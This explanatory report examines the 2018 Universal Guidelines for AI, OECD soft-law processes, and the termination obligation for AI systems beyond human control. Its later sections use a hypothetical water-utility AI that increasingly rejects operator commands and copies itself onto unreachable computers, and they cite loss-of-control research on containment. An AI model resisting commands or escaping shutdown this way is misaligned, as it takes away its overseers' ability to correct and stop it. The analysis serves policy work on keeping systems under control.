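# The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence and the duty to terminate AI systems beyond human control

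## The coalition, the OECD and what a guideline can do

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society groups, published the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The guidelines are twelve principles for the design and use of AI systems. Most of them protect people when a computer system helps make decisions about them, for example in hiring, lending or criminal sentencing. The twelfth, which the coalition named the termination obligation, gives the institution behind an AI system "an affirmative obligation" to terminate it once people can no longer control it. An institution here is any public or private body that develops or deploys an AI system, such as a ministry or a software company.

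The coalition wanted governments to write the guidelines into national law and international agreements. Whether any government did so with the twelfth depends on what counts as adoption. Governments can adopt several kinds of text, some of which no court will enforce, and rules about shutting down a machine can differ widely in what they require of the people in charge of it.

### The organisations behind the guidelines

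The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a research and advocacy group in Washington that goes to court, publishes reports and campaigns on privacy. According to EPIC's *Online Guide to Privacy Resources*, when the group was founded in 1994 its concerns included the sale of consumer data and the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the US government would have held.

In 1996 EPIC set up The Public Voice to bring more non-governmental organisations into the meetings where governments discussed the future of the internet. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute supported the early work, and EPIC now supports the coalition through its own fund, according to The Public Voice's website. The coalition usually held its conferences alongside official ones. The Public Voice's *International Civil Society Coalition To Discuss Global Privacy Standards* lists events in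 Ottawa in October 1998, on the opening day of a meeting of ministers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in Dubai in 2001 and in Honolulu in 2003. More than 150 people from 15 countries attended the event in Seoul in June 2008. The launch of the guidelines also coincided with an official meeting, the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018).

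The Seoul meeting also led to a permanent place for civil society at the OECD. Business and trade unions had had advisory committees there since 1962, and civil-society groups spent more than a decade seeking equal status, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. In December 2008 the OECD committee responsible for internet policy accepted a proposal from The Public Voice to create the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC). Civil society takes part in OECD digital policy through this council. To join, a person or group must endorse the declaration civil society issued at Seoul and show a commitment to the public interest. CSISAC excludes anyone who represents a business, a technical organisation or a government.

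The members elect a steering committee. Under CSISAC's rules, steering committee members may read every draft that the OECD makes available to its own committee members, provided they follow the OECD's disclosure rules. This lets them comment while a text can still be changed. The disclosure rules also make it hard for outsiders to find out later what civil society asked for and which government refused it.

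Marc Rotenberg, who teaches law at Georgetown University, has worked in all of these bodies. He co-founded EPIC, as Georgetown Law notes, and was its president when the guidelines came out. He also helped to draft them, according to *Marc Rotenberg*, his page in the OECD's directory of experts. In 2017 he came first in the election for the CSISAC steering committee, with 37 votes from 66 ballots, according to CSISAC (2021). That spring he had represented CSISAC on the steering group of an OECD project that brought together the digital work of 14 committees. EPIC (2017) announced that his new term would last two years, so it covered both the launch of the guidelines and the months in which the OECD prepared its own AI principles.

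Six days before the launch, a CSISAC notice also titled *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited the council's members to sign the guidelines. The council planned to make them the main reference for its own work on AI and to propose them to the OECD as a reference for policy. EPIC had led the work on the guidelines, and its coalition had created this channel to the OECD.

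Rotenberg left EPIC in the spring of 2020. The board of EPIC (2020) thanked him for his leadership and said that "the time has come for new leadership". On 1 July the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) in Boston announced that he would direct its new centre on AI policy. The centre became the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), now an independent non-profit incorporated in Washington, with Rotenberg as executive director. It trains people in AI policy, advises governments and publishes a yearly assessment of national AI policies. CAIDP lists promoting the Universal Guidelines as its first goal, ahead of monitoring how governments carry out the OECD's principles. EPIC stayed active in CSISAC and won a seat on the steering committee again in December 2021.

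These overlaps are common in advocacy, where a few committed people often do most of the work. But they mean that when EPIC or CAIDP credits the guidelines with influencing a government's text, the claim comes from people with a stake in the matter. The wording of the text is more reliable evidence.

### How the OECD makes a recommendation

The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries based in Paris. Its members include the United States, Japan, Korea and most of the European Union, but not China or India. Twenty governments signed the founding treaty, the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), which gave the organisation the aims of promoting economic growth, employment, living standards and trade. Much of its work is comparing national policies and agreeing on common standards, and it has issued standards on digital matters since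 the 1980s.

The organisation's Council adopts all its acts, and every member has a seat and one vote on it. The Council can take decisions, which bind the members, or make recommendations, which do not. Both normally require the agreement of all members. A government can block a text by voting against it, but if it abstains, the text can still pass and applies only to the other members.

This rule matters more to an advocacy group than any other, because a demanding sentence stays in the text only if no government objects to it. The easiest way to avoid an objection is to soften the verb or add "as appropriate".

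Most of the work takes place well before the Council meets. OECD staff do the research, and officials from the member countries discuss drafts in a specialised committee with the advisory bodies for business, labour, the technical community and civil society. For the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the committee on digital policy convened an informal group of over 50 experts, wrote a draft from the group's final paper and approved the draft in March 2019. The Council adopted it that May. CSISAC can argue its case in the committee but has no vote in the Council.

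The closing pages of OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sort the organisation's legal instruments into five categories:

- Decisions, which the Council adopts and which bind all members except those that abstained.
- Recommendations, which the Council adopts and which are not legally binding.
- Substantive Outcome Documents, such as ministerial declarations, which individual governments adopt at a meeting and which usually set out general principles or long-term goals.
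- International Agreements, which bind the countries that become parties to them.
- A remainder of arrangements and understandings, for example on officially supported export credits.

In June 2025 OECD (2025) counted around 500 instruments since its foundation, 270 of them in force. The vast majority are not binding.

### Why governments follow a text that does not bind them

A Recommendation is soft law, which means it commits its adherents politically but nobody can enforce it in court. The OECD expects that adherents "will do their best to implement" it. Adherents are the OECD's member countries and any others that choose to sign up. The OECD now lists 47 adherents to the AI principles.

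The OECD's lawyers say that members carry out most of its standards all the same. They attribute this to the evidence behind the standards, the consensus needed to adopt them, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. This is the organisation's account of its own success, but the history of privacy law supports it. The Privacy Guidelines (OECD, 1980), issued as a Recommendation, were the first set of privacy principles that governments agreed on internationally. EFF credits them with forming the basis of many countries' privacy laws. EFF has sat on the CSISAC steering committee, so it is not a complete outsider, but it has no obvious reason to flatter the governments concerned.

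There is a more recent case in AI. In a report to ministers, OECD (2024) noted that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had both adopted its revised definition of an "AI system". Wording from a non-binding text had thus entered two texts meant to be binding. But legislators need a definition anyway, and a shared one saves trouble for regulators and companies. A duty to shut a system down costs somebody money, so a government has much less reason to copy it from the OECD unprompted.

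The reviews also put mild pressure on governments. Officials in each participating jurisdiction report their AI policies to the OECD twice a year, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. For the 2024 report, the OECD also sent governments a questionnaire on the difficulties they had faced. A government that has done nothing will find this embarrassing, but it faces no penalty. The number of initiatives measures policy activity, not whether any company or ministry runs its AI systems differently.

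### Declaration, recommendation, treaty, statute

Anyone may write or sign a civil-society declaration such as the Universal Guidelines, without any government's involvement. On the day of the launch, EPIC reported endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations, among them the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Such endorsements show support and give campaigners something to present to officials, but they create no legal duty, even for the signatories. In the accompanying memorandum, The Public Voice explained that it chose the word "guidelines" because policy frameworks of that name are directed mainly at governments and companies, and it repeated its call for adoption in law.

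An intergovernmental recommendation differs in that governments negotiate and endorse it. They can hold one another to it at the next review, but a company that ignores it breaks no law.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a count of signatures can make it look stronger than it is. States usually sign first to signal their intention, then ratify to give formal consent to be bound. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up what it calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the number of signatories at 21. The EU signed in September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026, according to an earlier notice from the Council of Europe (2026). Canada and Japan both signed in February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention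 on Artificial Intelligence* listed no ratification by either in mid-2026.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and regulators and courts can apply it directly to a company or a public agency. The EU's AI Act, formally a regulation, works this way. Direct application matters for the termination obligation because The Public Voice placed that obligation on the institution that runs the system. A state that accepted the same obligation in a treaty would normally still have to pass a law before a software company had to obey it.

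### Three kinds of shutdown rule

Factory machines must have a working emergency stop, usually a large red button. The rule imposes a duty to be able to stop the machine. It doesn't require anyone to press the button at any particular moment, so a factory can comply for thirty years without using it.

The termination obligation is a duty to stop, like a bus company's duty to take a bus off the road when its brakes fail. The company may not wait for an inspector to notice or weigh the lost fares against the danger. Likewise, when humans lose control of an AI system, the institution must terminate it on its own initiative.

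A power to order a stop leaves the decision to a public authority. For example, a health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can order the owner to close. Until the inspector does so, the owner may be breaking hygiene rules but has no order to disobey.

All three can end with the same machine switched off, so they are easy to confuse in a legal text. For example, the current wording of Principle 1.4(b) of the OECD's AI principles, which are soft law, calls for mechanisms "as appropriate" so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is a provision for a red button. An operator could install the mechanism, knowingly leave the system running after it slipped out of control, and still comply with the paragraph's wording.

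One law can also combine a duty to be able to stop an AI system with a power to order a stop. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that homeland security officials could also order firms to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk.

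One objection to such proposals is that building a kill switch is easier than deciding how to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argued that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. On paper, the termination obligation addresses all three points by requiring the institution to terminate the system once human control is no longer possible.

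## The drafting and the twelve principles, 2018

### Sources in data protection law

The Universal Guidelines give rights to individuals and place duties on institutions. According to The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), a commentary that accompanied the twelve principles, the coalition took this division from fair information practices, the basic rules in data protection law for handling records about people. It chose the word "institution" over the more familiar "organization" to stress that the duties are permanent.

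Fair information practices date from 1973, when an advisory committee of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare reported on automated record systems. EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices* lists the committee's five rules:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the holder uses it.
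- People must be able to prevent the reuse of their information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
- Organisations that handle such records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

Governments then agreed on a longer version, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980). Under these Privacy Guidelines, whoever controls personal data should identify themselves, keep the data accurate and relevant, protect it with reasonable safeguards and be accountable for following the rules. The coalition's obligations on identification, data quality, cybersecurity and accountability extend these duties from records to the systems that use records to make decisions.

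The Privacy Guidelines also let governments make exceptions, for example for national security, as long as these are few and the public knows about them. The Universal Guidelines have no exceptions clause. That makes them stricter on paper, but a civil-society coalition can leave out exceptions more easily because it doesn't need governments to agree.

The coalition also drew on its own earlier work. On 3 November 2009 it launched the Madrid Privacy Declaration at a conference in Madrid, just before that year's meeting of the world's data protection commissioners. Zimmer (2009), in *Madrid Declaration*, reproduced the full ten-point text, which begins by reaffirming support for a worldwide framework of fair information practices, with obligations for those who collect personal information and rights for the people concerned. EPIC (2009) highlighted the declaration's bolder demand for a moratorium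 on new systems of mass surveillance, including facial recognition, until independent authorities had evaluated them. Nine years later in Brussels, the coalition again launched a short declaration with a list of signatures alongside the commissioners' meeting.

The memorandum's reference list also includes work on AI itself, such as the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, draft guidelines from the Japanese government, and statements by two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The oldest book on the list is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The coalition did not match principles to sources, and it wrote that some were new without identifying them.

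A month after the launch, Rotenberg (2018) said in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, a speech at the OECD, that many of the principles were familiar, while others dealt with particular challenges of AI. His examples of the latter were secret profiling and the termination of systems beyond human control. But the ban on secret profiling is close to the 1973 committee's ban on secret record systems. The termination obligation is much harder to trace to data protection law, which mostly concerns what an organisation may do with information, not whether it still controls its own AI systems.

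### Two weeks of redrafting

Rotenberg drafted the guidelines, according to his American Law Institute biography. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a technology policy scholar from Purdue University, helped develop them while a scholar in residence at EPIC, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI*.

Rotenberg asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, for comments on a one-page draft. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Microsoft and one of the advisers, visited EPIC to discuss the draft's demand for fairness. In EPIC's *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines* (2018), she objected that fairness is hard to define for an algorithm because "there is no source of ground truth". Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave decisions to people. Dwork disagreed because she thought AI systems did little worse than humans and a tool could be useful without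 being perfect.

The Public Voice coalition circulated a draft dated 9 October 2018, with an email address for comments and a space for signatories' names. Over the next two weeks, the coalition changed part of the preamble and nine of the twelve principles, including the condition that triggers the termination obligation. The principles on transparency, human determination and cybersecurity stayed the same. The table shows the other main changes.

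| Subject | Draft of 9 October | Final text of 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Primary responsibility (preamble) | Institutions that develop and deploy AI | Institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI |
| Identification | The public must know the "true operator" | The public must know the responsible institution |
| Fairness | No bias | No "unfair bias" |
| Accountability | Responsibility for decisions | Responsibility for decisions, and an adequate evaluation before deployment |
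| Quality of decisions | Accuracy, reliability, validity and replicability | Accuracy, reliability and validity |
| Data quality | Provenance, quality and relevance, with no secondary use beyond the original purpose | Provenance, quality and relevance |
| Public safety | Assess the risks | Assess the risks and implement safety controls |
| Profiling | No secret profile on an individual | No secret profiling system |
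| Scoring by governments | No "score" on citizens or residents | No "general-purpose score" on citizens or residents |

The coalition weakened the text in some ways but also made two substantive additions, evaluation before deployment and safety controls, which both cost money. The mention of funders could matter too, because research councils and ministries pay for many systems they never run.

The deletions included replicability, which means that someone else can put the same data through the same system and get the same result. Replicability would have helped outside auditors, but it is awkward for any company that keeps retraining its software. The coalition gave no reason in the memorandum for dropping it.

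The removal of the limit on secondary use is more surprising, because that limit had been part of fair information practices since 1973. The draft's version was stricter than the OECD's, which permits compatible new uses and makes exceptions for consent and legal authority, but the coalition removed the sentence altogether instead of adopting the OECD's wording. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which bears the same date as the guidelines, kept such a limit, so the regulators asked for more on this point than the privacy campaigners did. Developers often train AI systems on data collected for another reason, and the coalition may have feared that it would lose support among scientists if it called for a flat ban.

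The narrower ban on scoring is easier to defend. The draft would have prohibited a tax office's estimates of who is likely to underpay and the marks in state examinations, since both are scores on residents.

Some supporters may have signed before these changes. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) reproduced the draft's twelve principles and said readers could already sign.

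### The two rights

Suppose a national agency pays housing benefit to 100,000 households. It buys software that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. If the score passes 80, the agency suspends the payment and sends a letter. One letter goes to a cleaner who works for three employers and earns a different amount each month.

The guidelines would cover this system even if the software were only a set of fixed rules. The coalition chose not to define AI in the memorandum. It assumed only that AI involves some degree of automated decision-making, and it limited its concern to systems that affect people's rights.

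**1. Right to transparency.** The cleaner has the right to know the basis of the decision, including the factors, logic and techniques used. A letter citing only "irregularities" would not be enough. The agency would have to explain, for instance, that her variable income and two changes of address raised her score. In the memorandum, the coalition accepted that an individual may be unable to interpret a particular decision but still required that an explanation be possible. It also noted that elements of this right already existed in the US Privacy Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the Council of Europe's data protection convention.

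Three days after the launch, EPIC gave a broader reading in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), a submission to the US National Science Foundation. It wanted people to have access to the data and to know which humans had a part in the outcome. It also wanted institutions to publish their assessment results so that others could spot biases.

Dwork favoured making the code available but did not think it would solve the problem, according to EPIC. She was more interested in why two people who differ only in one minor factor, such as region, get different results. The cleaner would probably learn more from hearing that her score would have been 60 in the next town than from a list of forty factors.

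**2. Right to human determination.** Everyone has the right to a final determination made by a person. The coalition conceded in the memorandum that a person cannot always decide in advance. A self-driving car that has to brake within half a second can't wait for approval. The coalition therefore read the principle as requiring a human to assess the outcome when an automated system fails.

This turns a right to a human decision into something closer to a right of appeal. The benefits agency cannot use the need for speed as a justification, since a caseworker could read the file before the money stops. Yet the coalition's reading would probably allow the agency to suspend the payment first and review it later, and the cleaner could miss two months' rent in the meantime. The agency might also deny that its system had failed. The declaration by the International Conference of Data Protection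 and Privacy Commissioners was more exact. It supports people's right, where the law provides it, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, and where the law does not, a right to challenge the decision.

### The obligations on institutions

**3. Identification obligation.** The agency must tell the public which institution is responsible for the system. The coalition was worried that the operator of a system could know a great deal about a person who may not even know who the operator is. A letter from an unnamed "fraud prevention team" would not comply. It is harder to say whether the agency must also name the software company, because developers count as institutions too. The agency would be safest naming both itself and the company.

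**4. Fairness obligation.** Institutions must ensure that their systems "do not reflect unfair bias" or make impermissible discriminatory decisions. The word "unfair" was not in the draft. The coalition wrote in the memorandum that all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias, and that the task is to prevent unfair bias. It admitted that no simple test exists and that the answer often depends on context. This partly answers Dwork's objection, but it leaves a court or regulator with little to measure.

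On the coalition's reading, it isn't enough for an agency to show that its software's scores match its records. It must also consider injustices that existed before the system and that the system may amplify. Suppose the software learned from ten years of investigations in which the agency mainly checked people with foreign surnames. The records would contain more proven fraud among those people, so the software would flag them more often. EPIC gave a similar example from hiring, an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men because it had learned from the company's past employees, most of whom were men.

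**5. Assessment and accountability obligation.** The agency may deploy the system only after adequately evaluating its purpose, objectives, benefits and risks. The agency is responsible for the system's decisions and cannot shift the blame to the supplier if the cleaner complains. In the memorandum, the coalition extended the evaluation to the period after deployment and stated that its central purpose is to decide whether the system should exist. If the evaluation reveals substantial risks, the project should not go ahead.

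That rule is demanding for an agency that has already signed a contract and promised the finance ministry savings. But the guidelines do not require an outside evaluator or define "adequate", so the agency could evaluate the system itself and decide whether its own evaluation was adequate. EPIC's submission is more specific about what to examine. It asks for a review of individual, societal, economic, political and technological impacts, and for benchmarks that indicate when a system's balance of benefits and costs is no longer acceptable.

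**6. Accuracy, reliability and validity obligations.** The memorandum explains little about these three terms, except that readers should interpret them both separately and together. In ordinary use, accuracy is how often the system is right, reliability is whether it treats the same claim the same way each time, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

Accuracy alone can mislead. If 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, the software might catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the honest claims, which is 4,950 households. It would then classify about 95% of all claims correctly, but about 85% of the 5,850 households that lose their payment would have done nothing wrong.

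The cleaner's best argument might be about validity, if the software in practice detects irregular wages and not fraud. EPIC's submission adds that institutions should test a system again before using it on a different population. A model built on data about young Americans, for example, is unlikely to be valid for older people in Africa. The same would apply if our agency bought software that another country developed for its unemployment benefits.

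**7. Data quality obligation.** The agency must establish where its data came from and ensure its quality and relevance. An address register three years out of date would be a problem. In the memorandum, the coalition wrote only that this duty follows from the duty of accuracy. In its submission, EPIC again goes further and asks institutions to understand the social and political history of a dataset, which would include the investigators' past habits.

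The deleted sentence on secondary use would have mattered here. Suppose the agency obtains electricity records to check whether claimants live at their addresses. The energy company collected those records to send bills, so the draft would have forbidden the agency to use them. Under the final text, the agency only has to document where the records came from and show that they are relevant and of good quality. The cleaner would have to rely on data protection law for any stronger safeguard.

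**8. Public safety obligation.** Institutions must assess the risks of AI systems that direct or control physical devices, and implement safety controls. The benefits software controls no device, so this obligation doesn't apply to it. An eviction can still harm a family's health, but that kind of risk belongs in the general evaluation. The operator of a delivery robot, however, would have to consider what happens when a child runs in front of it and install a suitable control. The coalition's memorandum describes these measures as precautions "as appropriate", the same softening phrase that governments like to add to OECD texts.

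**9. Cybersecurity obligation.** Institutions must secure their systems against cybersecurity threats, since hostile actors may target even a well-designed system. The agency has to protect the bank details it holds for 100,000 households. It also has to protect the scoring, because a dishonest claimant with access to the software could work out which answers keep the score low.

If the agency tells honest claimants exactly how the scoring works, as the right to transparency seems to require, it also helps dishonest ones. The guidelines don't rank the principles or explain how to settle such conflicts, so a legislator who wanted to turn them into a statute would have to decide how to do so.

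### The two prohibitions and the final obligation

**10. Prohibition on secret profiling.** No institution may establish or maintain a secret profiling system. The coalition presented this in the memorandum as a consequence of the identification obligation, since people cannot hold an institution to account for a system they don't know about. The benefits agency would have to disclose that it scores every claim, including those it never acts on.

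The change from "profile" to "profiling system" may have weakened the ban. The draft would have barred the agency from keeping a hidden profile of the cleaner. Under the final wording, the agency could argue that a general announcement on its website is enough and that her own profile may stay confidential. If it suspends her payment, she can use the right to transparency to find out why. A neighbour with a score of 79 has no suspension to challenge and may never learn that he was close to one.

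**11. Prohibition on unitary scoring.** No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. This rule allows the fraud score as long as the agency uses it only to check benefit claims. If the government also used it to decide who gets a passport, a university place or a civil service job, the score would start to become general-purpose. The guidelines do not specify how many uses would make a score general-purpose.

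In the memorandum the coalition explained that such a score would determine a person's prospects in many areas of life at once. It compared the score with universal identification numbers, which data protection law already disfavours and sometimes prohibits. The ban applies only to national governments, so as worded it would not cover a city or a province. The coalition saw some risk that companies would develop unitary scores too, but thought that competition and regulation might restrain them, whereas nothing would counterbalance a government's score.

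Rotenberg told the OECD that this was perhaps the most important of the principles. He quoted the mathematician and author Cathy O'Neil on social credit scores and the spread of government surveillance, particularly in places such as China, and warned that other governments could too easily adopt such systems.

**12. Termination obligation.** An institution that has established an AI system must terminate it if human control of the system is no longer possible.

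### The launch in Brussels

The Public Voice released the guidelines on the afternoon of 23 October 2018, at a three-hour symposium in the Palais d'Egmont in Brussels. Only people registered for the commissioners' conference could attend, according to the event's programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018). Anita Allen, a philosopher and lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the keynote. The panels included five senior data protection officials, from Argentina, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Board. Gallia Daor, an OECD policy analyst, sat on the panel that Rotenberg moderated.

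It was a good audience for a text meant to become law, but the regulators' presence did not mean they had approved it. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Public Voice* reported that the panelists "officially published" the guidelines, which makes the occasion sound more official than it was. *Organised by The Public Voice*, on the website of the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, presented the symposium as the coalition's event.

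EPIC reported that one senior regulator, Giovanni Buttarelli, endorsed the guidelines at the symposium. He was the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The next day he opened the public session of the conference with a speech, *Choose Humanity* (Buttarelli, 2018), in which he told delegates that the conference was about the human values underlying privacy and data protection.

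Buttarelli's office had also co-written the commissioners' own declaration on AI with the French and Italian authorities, and fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it. Its six principles cover matters such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Under the declaration, organisations should give people enough information to enable "overall human control" of AI systems. It does not include a ban on general-purpose scoring or a duty to terminate a system, both of which Buttarelli was willing to endorse in a civil-society text.

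EPIC promoted the guidelines as the first human rights framework for AI. This is doubtful, because the coalition's reference list includes the Toronto Declaration, a statement on human rights and machine learning that Amnesty International and the digital-rights group Access Now launched in May 2018.

Allen backed the guidelines again at a press conference in Brussels. According to EPIC's *Professor Allen Backs AI Universal Guidelines at Press Event in Brussels* (2018), she singled out fairness, transparency and accountability as foundational principles. She also called for a comprehensive US privacy law.

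### Who signed and who did not

The coalition had collected many of its signatures before the launch. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* already listed more than 150 experts and 40 organisations, with representatives from over 30 countries. Two days after the release, EPIC (2018) reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations, and invited experts from every discipline to join. By 11 March 2019 the total had reached more than 250 experts and 60 associations in over 40 countries, according to EPIC (2019). The first increase of about 50 individuals had taken less than three days, while the next took more than four months.

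These figures come from the organisation that ran the campaign, and the published names suggest that nobody checked them carefully. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years* (2023) reproduces the signatories under the heading 2018. The list of organisations includes a random string of letters and numbers from Fiji. Three people appear twice among the individuals, and others describe themselves as an undergraduate student or a public supporter, so calling the whole group "experts" overstates their credentials. The heading is also slightly inaccurate, since Kanteron Systems' *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced that company's endorsement only in January 2020.

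Many of the signatories are prominent. The organisations include the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Privacy International, the Southern Poverty Law Center and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations. The individuals include the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial recognition, and Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard, who writes about surveillance by technology companies. O'Neil, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov and the law professor Frank Pasquale also signed, and the coalition had listed a book by each of these three among its sources. Dwork is not among the signatories.

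No government signed in its own name. Mexico's education ministry is listed among the organisations, but no official is named, so it is hard to know whether the ministry decided to sign or an employee filled in the form. None of the five data protection officials from the panels signed. No large AI company signed, although one individual gave Google as an employer. The companies that signed were mostly small, apart from the staffing group Adecco. It is therefore hard to tell from the list whether the institutions that would bear most of the duties were ready to accept them.

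Several other natural allies did not sign. Two Access Now staff members helped organise the symposium, but the group did not endorse the guidelines, and neither did EFF or the American Civil Liberties Union. ACM and IEEE had joined EPIC's petition that summer for public consultation on US AI policy, but people from both signed the guidelines only as individuals. Organisations of that size often need a board's approval before they endorse anything, and two weeks is a short time to get it. This can't be the whole explanation, because signing stayed open long after the launch.

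The signatories came mainly from privacy, consumer protection, law and computer science. Few were known for work on how people might lose control of advanced AI. Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on that danger, are not on the list, and neither is the Future of Life Institute, which had published the Asilomar principles.

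## What the termination obligation requires

### Who must act, and who decides

The termination obligation applies to "an institution that has established an AI system". The Public Voice's memorandum defines institutions as entities that develop and deploy AI systems, and the preamble to the guidelines adds those that fund them. Neither describes institutions as establishing systems. The memorandum uses "established" for the decision to go ahead with a project, so the duty most naturally falls on whoever put the system into service.

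The guidelines don't divide the duty to terminate among the organizations involved in a system. A water company might use AI software to run a city's pumps and set the chlorine dose, with a software firm that wrote the program, a cloud provider that hosts it and a ministry that paid for the project. The water company established the system in the ordinary sense of the word. But the software firm may be the only party that knows how to switch the program off cleanly, and the cloud provider could cut off the servers in a minute without knowing what the program does. A statute would have to name one of them or make each responsible for its own part.

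The termination obligation also has a small gap in its wording. It mentions only institutions that establish a system, while the ban on secret profiling covers those that "establish or maintain" one. If another firm bought the water company, it could argue that the obligation did not apply because it only maintained a system someone else had established. The omission is probably accidental, since the coalition stressed in the memorandum that the duties are ongoing.

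The obligation is affirmative in the legal sense, meaning that it requires the institution to do something rather than refrain from doing it. The institution must also decide, at least at first, whether the duty applies yet, because the principle mentions no regulator, court or outside expert. The same institution would lose money or face public embarrassment if it decided that the duty applied.

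### From "will lose control" to "no longer possible"

The Public Voice coalition's draft of 9 October 2018 required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The final text, two weeks later, required termination if "human control of the system is no longer possible". The draft covered an expected loss of control, whereas the final text applies only once control is already impossible. The coalition's memorandum gives no reason for the change.

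Suppose the water company's software begins to reject commands from the operators. The two wordings would have different consequences over the same week.

| Time | Event | Draft wording | Final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The software rejects 1 command in 10, up from 1 in 100 a month earlier. Engineers expect it to reject all of them by Friday. | The company must terminate it now, if it believes the forecast. | No duty yet. |
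| Wednesday | The software rejects half of all commands. Operators get their way by repeating them. | The company must terminate it, and the forecast is now hard to dispute. | No duty yet, because control is difficult but possible. |
| Friday, 9:00 | The software rejects every command. Engineers can still cut off its servers. | The company is several days late. | The company must terminate it, if "control" means control of its behaviour. |
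| Friday, 15:00 | A copy of the software is running on computers the company cannot reach. | The company can no longer comply in full. | Control is impossible on any reading, but the company can no longer comply in full. |

The draft would have protected the city better in this example, but it relied on a prediction. On Monday the software still obeys nine commands out of ten, and the cause may be a faulty sensor that a technician could replace within hours. To keep the system running, the company could argue that it will repair the software and therefore will not lose control, or that the word "will" requires near certainty. Under the final wording, the dispute is about whether human control is still possible now, which is easier for a court to settle but leaves less time to act.

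The coalition also changed whose control matters, from the institution's in the draft to that of humans in general in the final text. If hackers took over the pumps, the draft would have applied because the water company would have lost control. The final wording would not, since the hackers are human and control the system. The coalition can't have wanted that result, because it wrote in the memorandum that the guidelines should ensure that "people retain control over the systems they create". A legislator could fix the problem by referring to control by the people responsible for the system.

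The draft had the opposite fault. A company that hired a competent contractor to run its software would arguably have lost control of it, and would then have had to terminate a system that was working as intended. The reference to human control avoids this.

### Stopping a system that nobody controls

Read strictly, the final wording seems to impose a duty that no institution can carry out. If switching a system off is one way of controlling it, an institution that can do so still has control and has no duty to terminate. The duty arises only once the institution can no longer switch the system off.

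Some common definitions of control invite this reading because they include the ability to stop the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, drew on a definition from research on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as a risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

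The paradox disappears if we distinguish controlling a system's behaviour from being able to cut off what the system needs. A driver whose accelerator sticks can't control the car's speed with the pedal, but can still switch off the engine. Our water company has three similar options on Friday morning, none of which depends on the software following commands. It can have the cloud provider shut down the servers the software runs on. It can disconnect the software from the network, which leaves the program running but unable to send instructions to the pumps. Or it can cancel the passwords and permissions the software uses to operate the pumps.

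Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, based his emergency plan on a similar distinction. He adopted the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". In the costly cases, responders would contain the system by targeting the data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots it depends on. He saw no use for a response plan in the impossible cases and recommended preventing them.

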